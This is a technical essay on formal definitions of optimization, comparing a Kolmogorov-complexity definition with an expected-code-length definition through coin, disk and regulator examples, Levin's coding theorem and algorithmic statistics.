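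### How a simple state gives an optimizer away

If any ordering is allowed, we can give the top rank to whatever state a system ended in and call the system a powerful optimizer. Altair raised this paradox himself, and his answer follows the standard treatment of a similar puzzle about coins.

A fair coin gives every sequence of 20 flips the same probability, 2^(−20), but 20 heads in a row is still suspicious because an unfair coin could make that sequence much more likely. Altair gives a fair coin a prior probability of 0.999 and an always-heads coin 0.0001, leaving the rest for other kinds of unfair coin. The always-heads coin predicts 20 heads with certainty. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence gives 0.0001 for the always-heads coin and about 0.00000095 for the fair one, so the odds favor the always-heads coin over the fair one by about 105 to 1.

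For a jumbled sequence, the rival hypothesis is a coin certain to produce exactly that sequence. Its prior is so small that it cancels the advantage of predicting the sequence perfectly. Similarly, describing the supposed wish behind Yudkowsky's thirty flips takes as many bits as it saves.

Altair applies the same reasoning to a system found in some state x. We can set out his argument in four steps:

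1. Most systems reach their states by chance, but occasionally one contains a mechanism that optimizes.
2. An optimizing mechanism is far more likely than chance to bring a system to a state that looks special.
3. A state is special in the relevant sense if a short program can produce it, because Kolmogorov complexity registers any computable pattern.
4. So a system in a state of low complexity probably got there by some mechanism other than chance.

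An ordinary statistical test looks for one kind of pattern, such as too many heads or too few changes from heads to tails. A row of coins that matched the binary digits of π would pass many such tests, but anyone who learned of the match would stop believing that the coins had landed that way by chance. In the third step, Altair formalizes this intuition by taking all programs as the hypotheses and giving longer programs lower priors.

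Suppose a program of k bits has a prior of 2^(−k), and a program of 100 bits prints a certain row of 1,000 coins. Chance gives that row a probability of 2^(−1000). The program predicts the row with certainty, so after weighting by its prior, it is favored over chance by a factor of 2^900. For a typical toss, the shortest program has about 1,000 bits, so its prior is about as small as the row's probability under chance, and the program's advantage cancels automatically, as in the cancellation Altair described for the jumbled sequence.

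The second step is harder to defend, because it isn't clear why an optimizer should aim at states that look special. Altair argues that if a system contains the process that optimizes it, that process is only part of the system, so any description of the target it carries must be much smaller than a complete state. In a note to himself, he also planned a section on how Kolmogorov complexity covers every computable criterion at once, so that optimizing for any of them would show up as a fall in complexity.

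That last claim is too strong. "The number of coins that match r" is a computable criterion, because a program can contain the 1,000 digits of r and compare them with the row. A person who optimizes for it ends with a row as complex as a random toss. The argument from size does not rule this out if the system is only the row, because the written record is then outside the system.

In a further draft, Altair set out to extend the argument from single states to whole trajectories. He began by distinguishing orderings that have a least element from those that don't. Ranked by absolute value, the integers have a least element, 0, but in their usual order they have none. He didn't get much further, but the distinction matters for his proposal because a process that drives a number down to 0 ends in a state that a short program can print, so the state's complexity will normally have fallen.

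A process that drives a number ever higher has no such state to reach. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^m strings have complexity m or less. A counter that keeps reaching new numbers eventually uses up those strings, after which its complexity stays above m. Since this holds for every m, its complexity grows without limit, even though the counter climbs its ordering at every step. The growth is slow and dips at round numbers, but over the long run the state-complexity definition gives the wrong sign when the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

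### Evidence of optimization and a definition of it

Altair proposes to define optimization as a fall in complexity. His argument, if it works, supports the much weaker claim that low complexity is a sign of optimization.

A state can show signs of optimization even when none occurred during the period being considered. Suppose a mint delivers 1,000 coins in a tray, all heads up, and nobody touches them. An onlooker is right to conclude that chance didn't arrange them. But their complexity hasn't fallen since they arrived, so by the definition no optimization has occurred in that time. The onlooker is inferring how the state came about, possibly long ago, while the definition only compares the state's complexity at two particular times.

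The argument also rules out only chance as the cause of a simple state. A magnet under the table, a mold, or a printer stuck on one letter can produce such a state, just as a person with a plan can. Altair can accept some of these as optimizers, since he already accepts the ball in the crater.

More importantly, better evidence can override a sign. If we watch someone turn over coins until the row matches yesterday's record, we know that the person is optimizing, even though the finished row looks random. If a fall in complexity is only a sign of optimization, then the sign is just absent in this case, but if it defines optimization, then the person wasn't optimizing the row.

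In his drafts, Altair mostly treats complexity as evidence of an optimizer. He also mentions two ways to detect one that he finds more intuitive: checking whether the process still reaches its target in other environments, and looking inside it for sensors, actuators and an explicit criterion. In the comment thread where he made his proposal, he defined optimization as a state's movement up an ordering. He compared Yudkowsky's count to length, which measures an object without defining what an object is. The state-complexity definition agrees with Altair's definition only if the ordering ranks simpler states higher.

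Altair's later writing for Dovetail does not adopt the proposal. *Defining optimization*, a page of the group's wiki, calls finding a formal definition a core research problem and notes that none is generally accepted. It discusses the paradox of the trivial target but doesn't mention Kolmogorov complexity. In *About this wiki*, Altair identifies himself as the author and asks readers to take the wiki's statements about optimization as Dovetail's opinion. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* lists an optimizer's strength among the properties the group hopes to understand mathematically, again without choosing a measure.

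Daniel C develops a different form of this idea in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. He defines the entropy of a physical state as the complexity of the encoded state, which makes entropy an objective property of that one state, and he applies this definition to parts of a physical system.

### When the best state is a simple one

The weak step in Altair's argument was the link between optimizing and reaching a simple state. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) prove such a link under stated conditions. They study problems with a finite set S of candidate states and a computable function f that scores each one. The size of the problem is n, which is 1,000 for the coins.

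Their proof describes a state by its place in a ranking. A program can generate every member of S, compute the score of each, sort them from best to worst, and print the one in place j. Ties go to whichever state came first when the program generated the list. To do this, the program needs a description of S, a description of f and the number j. Writing K(x | n) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine already has n, we get

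K(x | n) ≤ K(S | n) + K(f | n) + K(j | n) + a constant.

For the coins, S is the set of all rows and f counts heads. A short instruction generates all the rows, another counts the heads in each, and the best row has j = 1. No term on the right then grows with the number of coins, so the best row must be simple. We already knew this because the best row is all heads, but the proof works without finding the best state first. The program can take a very long time to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only its length.

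The bound weakens as j, the row's place in the ranking, takes more bits to specify. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 rows with at most ten tails, so a row with ten scattered tails may need about 78 bits for j alone. For a typical row, j takes about 1,000 bits, and the bound is no longer informative.

The set S is usually simple when it contains every object of some kind. Dingle and Hutter illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. A short program could generate the whole library, but a typical book in it would take hundreds of pages to describe. A description of a random selection of the books, however, would have to list them all.

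The function f is a more serious restriction. In one of their examples, the score is closeness to a random string z, measured by the number of digits that differ. The description of f must include z, which takes about n bits, and the best state is z itself, just as the coin arrangement r was earlier. Another example assigns n people to n jobs using a table of how well each person suits each job. If the entries of the table are random, the best assignment typically takes about n log₂ n bits to describe.

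A complicated function can still have a simple optimum. Suppose that, in a row of coins, every pair earns a different positive amount when both show heads. The list of amounts may be enormous, but the best row is all heads because every amount is positive. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit.

It also allows a row that looks random to be the simple optimum, for instance if the score is closeness to the first n binary digits of π. Dingle and Hutter think this is less likely in physics problems, because physical laws seldom contain anything that can run arbitrary programs, but they cite chaotic systems such as the weather as a reason for doubt.

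Their paper contains proofs and worked examples but no new experiments or data. The closest thing to an empirical check is an example about how RNA molecules fold into structures. We can score each structure by how many RNA sequences fold into it. The set of sequences and the folding rule are both simple, so the top-scoring structure should be simple too. Researchers already knew that it is the structure with no bonds, which fits the theory, but one case can't show how often real objectives satisfy the theory's conditions. Dingle and Hutter also warn that the constants may hide the effect in small objects.

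Dingle's earlier *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) derived the same bound but drew a stronger conclusion, that optimal shapes under the laws of physics and engineering will be simple, regular and symmetric. The 2026 paper claims only that extremes are more likely to have low complexity under certain circumstances, and it gives much more space to the exceptions.

Even where all the conditions hold, the result isn't enough to support Altair's definition. A simple objective then has a simple best state, but a process can reach a simple state without doing well by that objective. Given n, the last place in the ranking is as easy to specify as the first, so the worst state is also simple. For the coins, the worst row is all tails. The state exactly halfway down the ranking is simple for the same reason.

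We also can't tell from a simple state which objective a process was pursuing. Dingle and Hutter show that two simple functions are far more likely to share a best state than two random ones, because the best states of simple functions come from a small set. The row of all heads is best if the objective is to maximize heads, worst if it is to maximize tails, and tied for best if it is to maximize the number of neighboring coins that match. The alternating row is tied for worst on that last objective.

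### The coins under both definitions

The row of all heads is the earlier string of 1,000 zeros, and the alternating row needs only a slightly longer instruction containing the same number. A typical toss takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and so does r, which began as a typical toss.

The table compares these values with the code lengths under the two earlier target models. In one, each coin is heads with probability 0.99, and in the other, each coin agrees with the record of r with probability 0.99. The table also includes a row of all tails. All values are in bits. The constants depend on the reference machine, and the comparison assumes they are small compared with 1,000.

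| State of the row | Kolmogorov complexity | Code length, target all heads | Code length, target r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | at most about 18 + a constant | 14.5 | about 3,329 |
| Alternating | at most about 18 + a slightly larger constant | 3,329 | about 3,329 |
| Typical toss | about 1,000 | about 3,329 | about 3,329 |
| The arrangement r | about 1,000 | about 3,329 | 14.5 |
| All tails | at most about 18 + a constant | 6,644 | about 3,329 |

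Both definitions count it as optimization when someone starts with a typical toss and turns every coin to heads. The complexity falls by nearly 1,000 bits, and the code length for the target of all heads falls by about 3,315 bits. The definitions also partly agree about partial progress. A row with 900 heads in random positions has a complexity of roughly 470 bits, so turning most of the coins to heads already counts under both.

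The two measures disagree when someone starts from all tails. Turning all 1,000 coins to heads shortens the code by about 6,629 bits, the largest improvement possible under that model. The complexity hardly changes, because a row of all tails is as simple as a row of all heads. If the person turns the coins in a random order, the complexity rises to around 1,000 bits and then falls. By this measure, the first half of the job counts as the opposite of optimization and the second half as optimization, although every coin turned brings the row closer to the same goal.

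Someone who arranges a typical toss into the alternating pattern scores nearly 1,000 bits under the state-complexity definition and roughly zero under either target model in the table. This disagreement is less troubling, because if the person wanted an alternating row, we should have chosen a different M2. The state-complexity definition has the advantage of detecting the change even when we don't know what the person wanted.

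### A wiped disk

Suppose a disk holds 8 billion bits, about a gigabyte, and is full of photographs whose shortest description takes 4 billion bits. A fault or an intruder then overwrites the entire disk with zeros. A program can now print the contents from a fixed instruction and the number 8 billion, which takes about 44 bits to write in self-delimiting form. The complexity has fallen by almost 4 billion bits, so by the state-complexity definition the disk has been greatly optimized, even though its owner has lost all the photographs.

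Altair can reasonably answer that an ordering need not express anyone's preferences, and that a program that wipes disks is an optimizing system in Flint's sense because it reaches the same small target from any starting contents. On this view, the definition correctly classifies the wipe as optimization, and the owner objects to its direction. The expected-code definition gives the same result if M2 favors blank disks and the opposite result if M2 favors the photographs.

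The answer doesn't help if the intruder overwrites the disk with random digits instead. The photographs are equally lost, but the complexity rises from 4 billion bits to about 8 billion, so the definition gives a large negative number. It also gives a negative number when the owner fills a blank disk with photographs, because anything worth storing is more complex than the zeros it replaces.

The same thing happens with buildings. Scattered lumber is complex, and making it into a house may well simplify the site. But if the supplier delivers identical boards in a neat stack, a short description covers the stack, while a description of the house must include the builders' plans, so complexity rises during construction. Wentworth could deal with the blank wall and its cubbyholes by choosing an M2 that gives the blank wall a longer code, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't allow a comparable choice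 of model.

The formula handles one of the hard cases in *Defining optimization*. A bottle cap keeps water inside when it could otherwise have gone almost anywhere, yet hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. The complexity of the contents stays about the same while the capped bottle sits still, so the formula gives roughly zero. But it also gives zero for a person who guards a row of coins that are all heads. Each time a stranger turns over a coin, the complexity rises by about 10 bits, enough to identify the coin, and it falls by the same amount when the guard turns the coin back. The guard keeps the row in a narrow target, which is optimization in Flint's sense. To count the guard's work as optimization, we would have to compare the row with what would have happened without the guard, which is the kind of comparison Altair's proposal was meant to avoid.

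### Reaching r on purpose

The arrangement r is a harder case for the definition than the disk. Someone who turns over coins in a randomly tossed row until it matches yesterday's record is optimizing in Flint's sense, just as the builders of a house are. But the row's complexity is about 1,000 bits both before and after. If the coins had started as all heads, the complexity would have risen by nearly 1,000 bits, and under the definition, setting the key to a lock would count as the reverse of optimization.

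The best defense is to enlarge the system to include the written record as well as the coins. This may be justified, because Altair's argument from size assumed that the optimizer is part of the state. Before the person starts, the coins and the record are unrelated strings of 1,000 digits, and describing both takes about 2,000 bits. Afterwards they are identical, so a program can store the digits once and print them twice. The complexity of the enlarged state falls by about 1,000 bits, as we would want.

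But other changes to the enlarged state produce the same fall in complexity. The person could leave the coins alone and rewrite the record to match them, which would destroy the only copy of the key. Burning the record and leaving a blank sheet would also produce this fall. So would setting every coin to the opposite of what the record shows, because a short instruction can reverse all the digits. That row doesn't open the lock and is the worst one possible for the person's purpose, just as the worst string in Dingle and Hutter's example is z with every digit flipped.

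## Kolmogorov complexity as the code length of one universal model

The state-complexity definition has an implicit target model, although its formula does not contain one. Self-delimiting programs form a prefix code, so the lengths K(x) are code lengths, which correspond to probabilities. The reference machine determines the probability distribution. With that distribution as M2, Altair's proposal is a special case of Wentworth's, up to a constant.

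### Random programs

Suppose we feed the reference machine random bits, tossing a fair coin each time it reads a digit. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), because l tosses have to match it. The universal distribution m gives each string x the probability that the machine outputs x and halts:

m(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

We can add these probabilities because no program is the beginning of another, so no run of tosses can match two of them. The total over all strings is less than 1, since some runs of tosses make the machine run forever. Dividing every m(x) by the total would make them sum to 1, but it would shorten all the code lengths by the same amount, so comparisons between states wouldn't change.

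K(x) depends only on the shortest program for x, while m(x) depends on all of them. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Nate Soares argues that a measure of complexity should count them all. Suppose exactly two programs, both 17 bits long, produce an object. Its Kolmogorov complexity is 17 bits. But 2^(−17) + 2^(−17) = 2^(−16), so its complexity by Soares's measure, −log₂ m(x), is 16 bits. Similarly, 256 programs of equal length count as much as one program that is 8 bits shorter.

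Soares's reason is that programs often contain arbitrary conventions. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene needs an origin, such as the center or a corner of the room, and a direction for each axis. Specifying these choices takes bits, even though other choices would work as well. If there is a similar program for every possible choice, adding up the programs' probabilities gives a code length that doesn't include those bits.

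Soares also points out that his measure is a cross-entropy. If a distribution gives all its probability to x, and we encode its outcomes with a code made for m, the expected code length is −log₂ m(x). This is the case of the expected-code definition where the outcome model M1 is certain to produce x and the target model M2 is m.

The idea of counting all programs, rather than only the shortest, is old. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes Solomonoff's objection to using only the shortest description. It also quotes a 1988 paper in which Charles Bennett gives two programs of k + 1 bits the same weight as one program of k bits. Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights hypotheses by their simplicity, also depends on the sum of the programs' weights. In Soares's example, one 4-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0 and three 5-bit programs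 predict that it is 1. Their total weights are 1/16 and 3/32, so the theory favors 1, although the shortest program predicts 0. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* therefore builds the theory directly on the probability of sampling a hypothesis.

### Levin's coding theorem

If K(x) and −log₂ m(x) could be far apart, we would have to choose between them. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, rules this out for finite strings:

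K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1).

Here O(1) stands for an error that stays within a fixed limit for every x. The limit depends only on the reference machine.

Half of the theorem is immediate. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large and −log₂ m(x) is at most K(x). For the other half, we have to show that if many long programs output x, then some short program does too. Lang's *The Coding Theorem: A Link between Complexity and Probability* (2025) gives an elementary proof that constructs the short program:

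1. Run all programs side by side, one step at a time, so that those that never halt can't hold up the others. For each string x, keep a running total of 2^(−l) for every program of length l that has halted with output x. The total never falls, and it approaches m(x).
2. Whenever the total for x first reaches 2^(−k) for some whole number k, reserve a code word of k + 1 digits for x. If it passes several of these thresholds at once, reserve a word only for the largest.
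3. Check the Kraft budget. If the largest threshold that x ever reaches is 2^(−k), its code words use up at most 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + … = 2^(−k), which is no more than m(x). Together, the words for all strings therefore use up at most 1.
4. To decode a word, repeat the whole procedure until it reserves that word, and print the string that the word belongs to.

The total for x never reaches the next threshold up, 2^(−k+1), so m(x) is at most 2^(−k+1). The shortest word for x, which has k + 1 digits, is therefore at most 2 digits longer than −log₂ m(x). The decoding procedure on the reference machine is the same for every string, so it adds a fixed number of bits, c. So K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + c.

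In the second step, we have to hand out code words without knowing which lengths will come up later. Lang's method cuts up the budget as requests arrive. If the first request is for a 3-digit word, we cut the budget into the words 1, 01, 001 and 000, hand out 000 and keep the rest. A later request for 1 digit gets 1, and a request for 2 digits gets 01. If no piece of the right size is left, we cut up the smallest piece that is larger. The remaining pieces always have different sizes, so if all of them are too small, they add up to less than the request, and the request would exceed the budget.

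For example, suppose exactly 1,024 programs output x, each 60 bits long. Then m(x) is 2^(−50), and x gets a code word of at most 52 digits. If the decoder takes 300 bits, the new program has up to 352 bits and is longer than the original ones. But the decoder's length doesn't grow with x, so K(x) can exceed −log₂ m(x) by at most 302 bits on such a machine, however many programs output x. Lang adds that the theorem requires self-delimiting programs. Without them, the error can grow with the logarithm of the complexity.

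After readers pointed out this limit, Soares added notes to his post accepting it. He also withdrew most of his conjecture that using K made the field's theorems so awkward. He still thought the gap could matter for physics, whose laws allow many equivalent descriptions of the same world. If the limit were 10 bits, a large cluster of long programs could have up to 1,024 times the probability of any single short program. This is a reasonable point about which hypotheses to believe, but 10 bits make little difference to measuring optimization when the states being compared differ by hundreds of bits.

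The coding theorem has no exact counterpart for infinite sequences. In that setting, the probability that a machine's endless output begins with x replaces m(x), and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x replaces K(x). Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, cites a proof by Péter Gács that the difference between the two measures has no fixed limit. Gács's lower bound on the gap, which holds for infinitely many strings, grows extremely slowly with their length. This would matter for measuring optimization over an unending history, but a state of a finite system is a finite string, so the coding theorem applies.

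### An agent that wants simplicity

If the target model is m, a state x has code length −log₂ m(x), which equals K(x) up to a constant. The drop in Kolmogorov complexity between two states therefore equals the drop in code length under m, again up to a constant. This makes the state-complexity definition a special case of the expected-code definition, with m as M2. In the earlier comparison of coin arrangements, the column of Kolmogorov complexities can be read as code lengths for a third target.

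Every target model also gives a utility function. For m it is

u(x) = log₂ m(x) = −K(x) + O(1),

so the state-complexity definition describes an agent that wants the state to be simple and cares about nothing else. Altair left out the utility function, but his measure corresponds to one, and even the scale is fixed, at one unit of utility for each bit of program length.

A gamble shows how unusual these preferences are. Suppose the agent can have a row of 1,000 coins with 800 heads in random positions, which has a complexity of about 730 bits, or take even odds of getting either all heads or a typical toss, which averages roughly 500 bits plus some overhead. It prefers the gamble because that average is lower. Someone who wants as many heads as possible prefers the certain row, since the gamble yields only 750 heads on average.

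The objection about the wiped disk now reduces to the fact that this agent and the disk's owner want different things. Any M2 gives misleading results when applied to a person who wants something else. Altair's proposal has the advantage that nobody needs to choose a goal, but that is because the reference machine already contains one.

### When a short code implies a simple state

The universal distribution also sets a limit on every other target model that a program can compute. Let P be such a model, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that computes P(x), to any desired accuracy, for whatever x we give it. Then for every state x,

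K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + O(1).

To prove this for a finite list of states, we can write a program for x in two parts. The first part is the shortest program for P, with K(P) bits. The second is the code word for x in Shannon's code for P, with about −log₂ P(x) bits. Fixed instructions make the machine compute the probabilities, rebuild the table of code words and look up x. Both parts are self-delimiting, so the machine can separate them. Grünwald and Vitányi state the same result as a comparison of probabilities, which also covers infinite lists: m(x) is always at least P(x) times 2^(−K(P)−c), for some constant c. This is why they call m universal.

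Suppose the model that gives each of 1,000 coins probability 0.99 of heads takes 100 bits to describe. A row with ten tails has a code length of about 81 bits under this model, so its complexity is at most about 181 bits plus a constant, wherever the tails are. Turning over coins in a typical toss until only ten tails remain therefore lowers the complexity by more than 800 bits, minus the constant. The two definitions must agree here because the target is simple and the starting state is complex.

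The inequality limits the complexity of the final state, but not how far the complexity falls, because the starting state may already be simple.

The converse is false. Under the 0.99 model, a row of all tails and a row of alternating coins are both simple but have very long codes. A target model usually favors one small group of states, and many kinds of simple states fall outside that group.

If P is complex, the inequality gives almost no information about an arrangement's complexity. The arrangement r has a code length of only 14.5 bits under the target model built around yesterday's record, but a program for this model must contain the record, which takes about 1,000 bits. The inequality therefore limits the complexity of r to at most about 1,015 bits plus a constant, and nearly the same limit holds for every row of 1,000 coins. The inequality is more informative as a lower bound on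 the model's complexity. Since K(r) is about 1,000 bits, any model that encodes r in 14.5 bits must take at least about 985 bits to describe, minus a constant.

### A target for every outcome

Wentworth's definition takes M2 as given, but often we see only the outcome and want to know whether anything was aiming at it. Altair's paradox about orderings then also applies to the choice of M2. Suppose somebody tosses 1,000 coins carelessly and they land in an arrangement q. An M2 that gives q probability 1 makes the toss a perfect optimization, and we can choose such an M2 for any outcome.

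Yudkowsky and Altair both answered such cases by counting the bits needed to describe the supposed goal. With K(P) defined, we can apply their remedy to target models exactly, by judging each proposed M2 by the total

K(M2) + log₂ 1/P(x | M2).

This is the length of a two-part description of x, in which the first part describes the model and the second picks out the state. The model that assigns probability 1 to q saves the 1,000 bits needed to list the coins but takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so there is no net saving. The model that assigns probability 1 to all heads also saves 1,000 bits, but takes only a few to describe.

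Adding K(M2) to the code length doesn't change the amount of optimization for a given target. We measure the state before and after with the same M2, so K(M2) cancels when we subtract. The added term only affects whether we have reason to believe in the target.

The remedy guards well against coincidence. Suppose some model, chosen after the coins have landed, gives a total of 1,000 − s bits. By the inequality, the row's complexity is at most 1,000 − s bits plus a constant, and the earlier count of short programs shows how rarely a careless toss is that simple. Luck is therefore very unlikely to produce a large saving, however cleverly we search for a target afterwards. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove a similar limit for sources other than fair coins.

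Checking that the state is a typical outcome of M2 is not enough, because the length of the model's description also matters. Vereshchagin and Shen measure typicality with the randomness deficiency, −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P), where K(x | P) is the complexity of x for a machine that already has P. A deficiency near zero means that x has no special features that P fails to explain. Suppose a model gives probability 1/2 each to r and to an unrelated random row. One bit is then enough to pick out r, and r is perfectly typical of the model, yet describing the model takes about 2,000 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen show that whenever a model fits this well but has such an excessively long description, there is a simpler model that fits about as well.

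### Why the charge leads back to K

We might now hope to find the true target by choosing the M2 with the smallest total. But by the inequality, the total can't be less than K(x), apart from a constant. And a model that is certain of x always reaches this minimum, because describing it takes K(x) bits plus a constant and the second part then takes none. So

the smallest value of K(M2) + log₂ 1/P(x | M2) is K(x) + O(1).

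Counting the length of the target's description therefore leads back to the state-complexity definition. This also explains the main disagreement between the two definitions. Wentworth measures the states before and after with the same target model. Measuring both by Kolmogorov complexity is like choosing a new target for each state and adding the length of its description each time. When someone turns a row of coins from all tails to all heads, the target "all tails" fits the first row as well as "all heads" fits the second, so the Kolmogorov complexity barely changes.

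The smallest total also does not identify a target. For the careless toss q, the model that makes all rows equally likely and the model that is certain of q both have totals of about 1,000 bits. Yet the first implies that none of the coins was placed deliberately, and the second implies that all of them were.

Semenov and colleagues make the same correction to a common account of the minimum description length principle, a statistical method that chooses the hypothesis giving the shortest two-part description of the data. They point out that a hypothesis allowing only the observed data always achieves the minimum total length, whereas the common account says that a fairly simple, but not too simple, hypothesis does. Among the descriptions close to the minimum, they recommend one with a short first part.

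### Separating structure from accident

This further rule goes back to Kolmogorov, who presented it to the Moscow Mathematical Society in 1974. He used finite sets as models, with all members of a set equally likely. If a set S contains x, we can describe x by describing S and then giving x's position in a list of its members. This takes K(S) + log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Grünwald and Vitányi call a shortest program for S an algorithmic sufficient statistic of x if this total equals K(x), up to a constant. The statistic is minimal if no simpler set also reaches that total. The set then contains the structure of x, and the position in the list is accidental detail. Semenov and colleagues quote an illustration in which the structure of the *Mona Lisa* would be the painting apart from its brush strokes.

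The table gives the number of bits needed to describe a row of 1,000 coins, with 900 heads in random positions, under each of four possible models. The figures leave out constants and small overheads and assume that the machine already has the number of coins.

| Model for the row | Describing the model | Picking out the row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rows with exactly 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
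| One of 2^200 equal parts of that set | 210 | 264 | 474 |
| This row only | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The last three models reach the minimum. The simplest of them is the set of rows with exactly 900 heads, so by Kolmogorov's rule the number of heads is structure and their positions are accidental. The third model shows why we should prefer the larger set. As Vereshchagin and Shen explain, we can always move bits from the second column to the first by dividing a set into parts and naming the part that contains x, but we can't always move them back.

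The number of heads isn't always worth describing. With 600 heads, describing it takes 10 bits and saves about 34, for a net gain of 24. With 550 heads, the net gain is about 2.5 bits, which is too small to mean much when every total is uncertain by a constant. Vereshchagin and Shen warn that, in general, a model's simplicity trades off gradually against the quality of its fit, with no exact point at which to stop.

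The rule also depends on which models are allowed. If m were a candidate, it would always win, because a fixed program can approximate m ever more closely from below, and m gives every state x a code length of about K(x). Every outcome would then have the same uninformative explanation, that simple things are likely. Vereshchagin and Shen require a program that computes the model's probabilities to any chosen accuracy or, for a set, prints the complete list of its members. This excludes m, because no such program exists for it.

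There are also strings for which the rule separates nothing. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in a paper also called *Algorithmic Statistics*, study rare objects whose minimal sufficient statistic is at least as complex as the object. The rule would classify every detail of such a string as structure, even though nobody had arranged it. These strings hardly ever arise by chance. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the probability that a random process produces a string with no good model of about α bits or less shrinks roughly as 2^(−α).

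A more ordinary difficulty is that structure and target can differ. Suppose a worker tries to turn every coin to heads but succeeds with each coin only nine times out of ten, leaving a row with about 900 heads. The rule picks out the set of rows with exactly as many heads as this one. That set describes the outcome, as the outcome model M1 should, but the worker's target was all heads. Another worker, told to leave exactly 900 heads and put the tails anywhere, could produce the same row, so we can't tell from the row alone which worker made it. We would need other evidence, such as what each worker does after someone else turns some of the tails to heads.

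For the arrangement r, the rule gives the wrong answer. The simplest model that reaches the minimum is the set of all rows, so every coin in r counts as accidental, as in the careless toss q. The answer changes if the machine is given yesterday's record as an input that doesn't count toward the code length. The model "the row matches the record" then takes only a few bits to describe and saves about 1,000 bits. But whoever supplies the record must already suspect that it matters.

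## Single outcomes and distributions

So far, the search for a target has relied on one finished row of coins. Writers on information theory usually say that Kolmogorov's measure suits a single object like this, while Shannon's needs a distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi organize their comparison of the two theories around that contrast. Ruffini (2025) uses it in *The Algorithmic Regulator* to explain why he studies control systems with Kolmogorov complexity. He wants to assess one run of a system, and entropy is undefined without a distribution.

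Ruffini is right about entropy, but a Shannon code also gives each state a length. Once someone has chosen M2, the single row x has a code length of log₂ 1/P(x | M2). All heads takes 14.5 bits under the 0.99 model even if no other row ever occurs. A single row has no entropy, because entropy is an average over the rows that might have occurred, and only an outcome model M1 gives their probabilities. With M1 we can also average Kolmogorov complexities, weighting each K(x) by the probability of x.

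| Quantity | Needs M1? | Needs M2? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity of one state | no | no |
| Code length of one state | no | yes |
| Entropy | yes | no |
| Average Kolmogorov complexity | yes | no |
| KL divergence of M1 from M2 | yes | yes |
| Expected code length | yes | yes |

The two definitions of optimization therefore differ in two ways. Altair's measures the length in bits of a program for one state, while Wentworth's measures an average length in bits, using a code for M2. Some of their disagreements come from the averaging alone, most clearly in cases of luck.

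### Lucky coins and a jammed machine

Suppose someone tosses 20 fair coins that were lying in a jumbled row, and they all land heads, which has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of happening. If the reference machine already has the number of coins, a fixed instruction is enough to print the new row, whereas printing the jumbled row also required about 20 binary digits. The Kolmogorov complexity has therefore fallen by about 20 bits, plus or minus a constant that could be just as large for so few coins. If the constant is small, the toss counts as optimization under the state-complexity definition, even though nobody steered the coins.

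A lucky toss doesn't change the expected code length. Here θ means "toss each coin fairly" both before and after the toss, so M1 stays the same too. Under the 0.99 model, the expected code length for 20 tossed coins is 66.6 bits however they land, so no optimization has occurred by the expected-code definition.

Averaging prevents the mistake. The code length of the actual row fell from about 67 bits to 0.3, so a version of Wentworth's definition that used only the actual state would also count the toss as optimization. So does Yudkowsky's measure, which gives the toss 20 bits, the highest possible score. His *Measuring Optimization Power* briefly describes an alternative that rates a plan instead of an outcome, by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility as high. This requires a utility function and either the probabilities of the plan's consequences or repeated measurements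 of them. A careless toss is an ordinary plan for getting heads, so it would score low even when it succeeds.

The argument in Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* implies that an onlooker who saw only the 20 heads would have good reason to suspect a trick coin. The onlooker would be wrong this time, but could find out by asking for another toss. A high score is also not always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

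Ruffini also considers how far complexity can fall by chance. He models a regulator, such as a thermostat, and the world it regulates as two programs that exchange signals. The regulator's score is the complexity of the world's output when the regulator is off minus the complexity when it is on. Suppose the world flips some of the regulator's bits according to a fixed pattern and prints the result. If the regulator sends random bits, the output is just as random, and the probability that its complexity is at least Δ bits below its length is at most 2^(1−Δ). For Δ = 20, this probability is at most 1 in 524,288.

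This limit depends on different signals producing different outputs. Ruffini also describes a world without that property. We can picture it as a radio that prints 1,000 digits of stored static, unless the first few digits it receives match a trigger, when it prints only zeros. If the trigger is ten 1s, random signals match it once in 1,024 tries on average, and the complexity of the output then falls by nearly 1,000 bits. Ruffini's own trigger is a run of 0s, but his switched-off regulator also sends 0s, so the radio would print zeros even with the regulator off. In a world like this, a little luck can cause a very large fall in complexity.

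Ruffini accepts that one run proves little, so he uses probabilities over programs, with a prior of 2^(−length). His main theorem concerns the information shared by the regulator and the world, measured as the number of bits saved by describing them together. For any particular pair, the upper limit on its probability halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of the score. He concludes that after a high score, the two are exponentially unlikely to share little information.

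The theorem holds for each pair, but I don't think the conclusion follows. A regulator that always sends 1s silences the radio without containing any information about the static. Each pattern of static has a prior of roughly 2^(−1000), but there are 2^1000 patterns, so the combined probability of all these radios doesn't shrink as the static gets longer.

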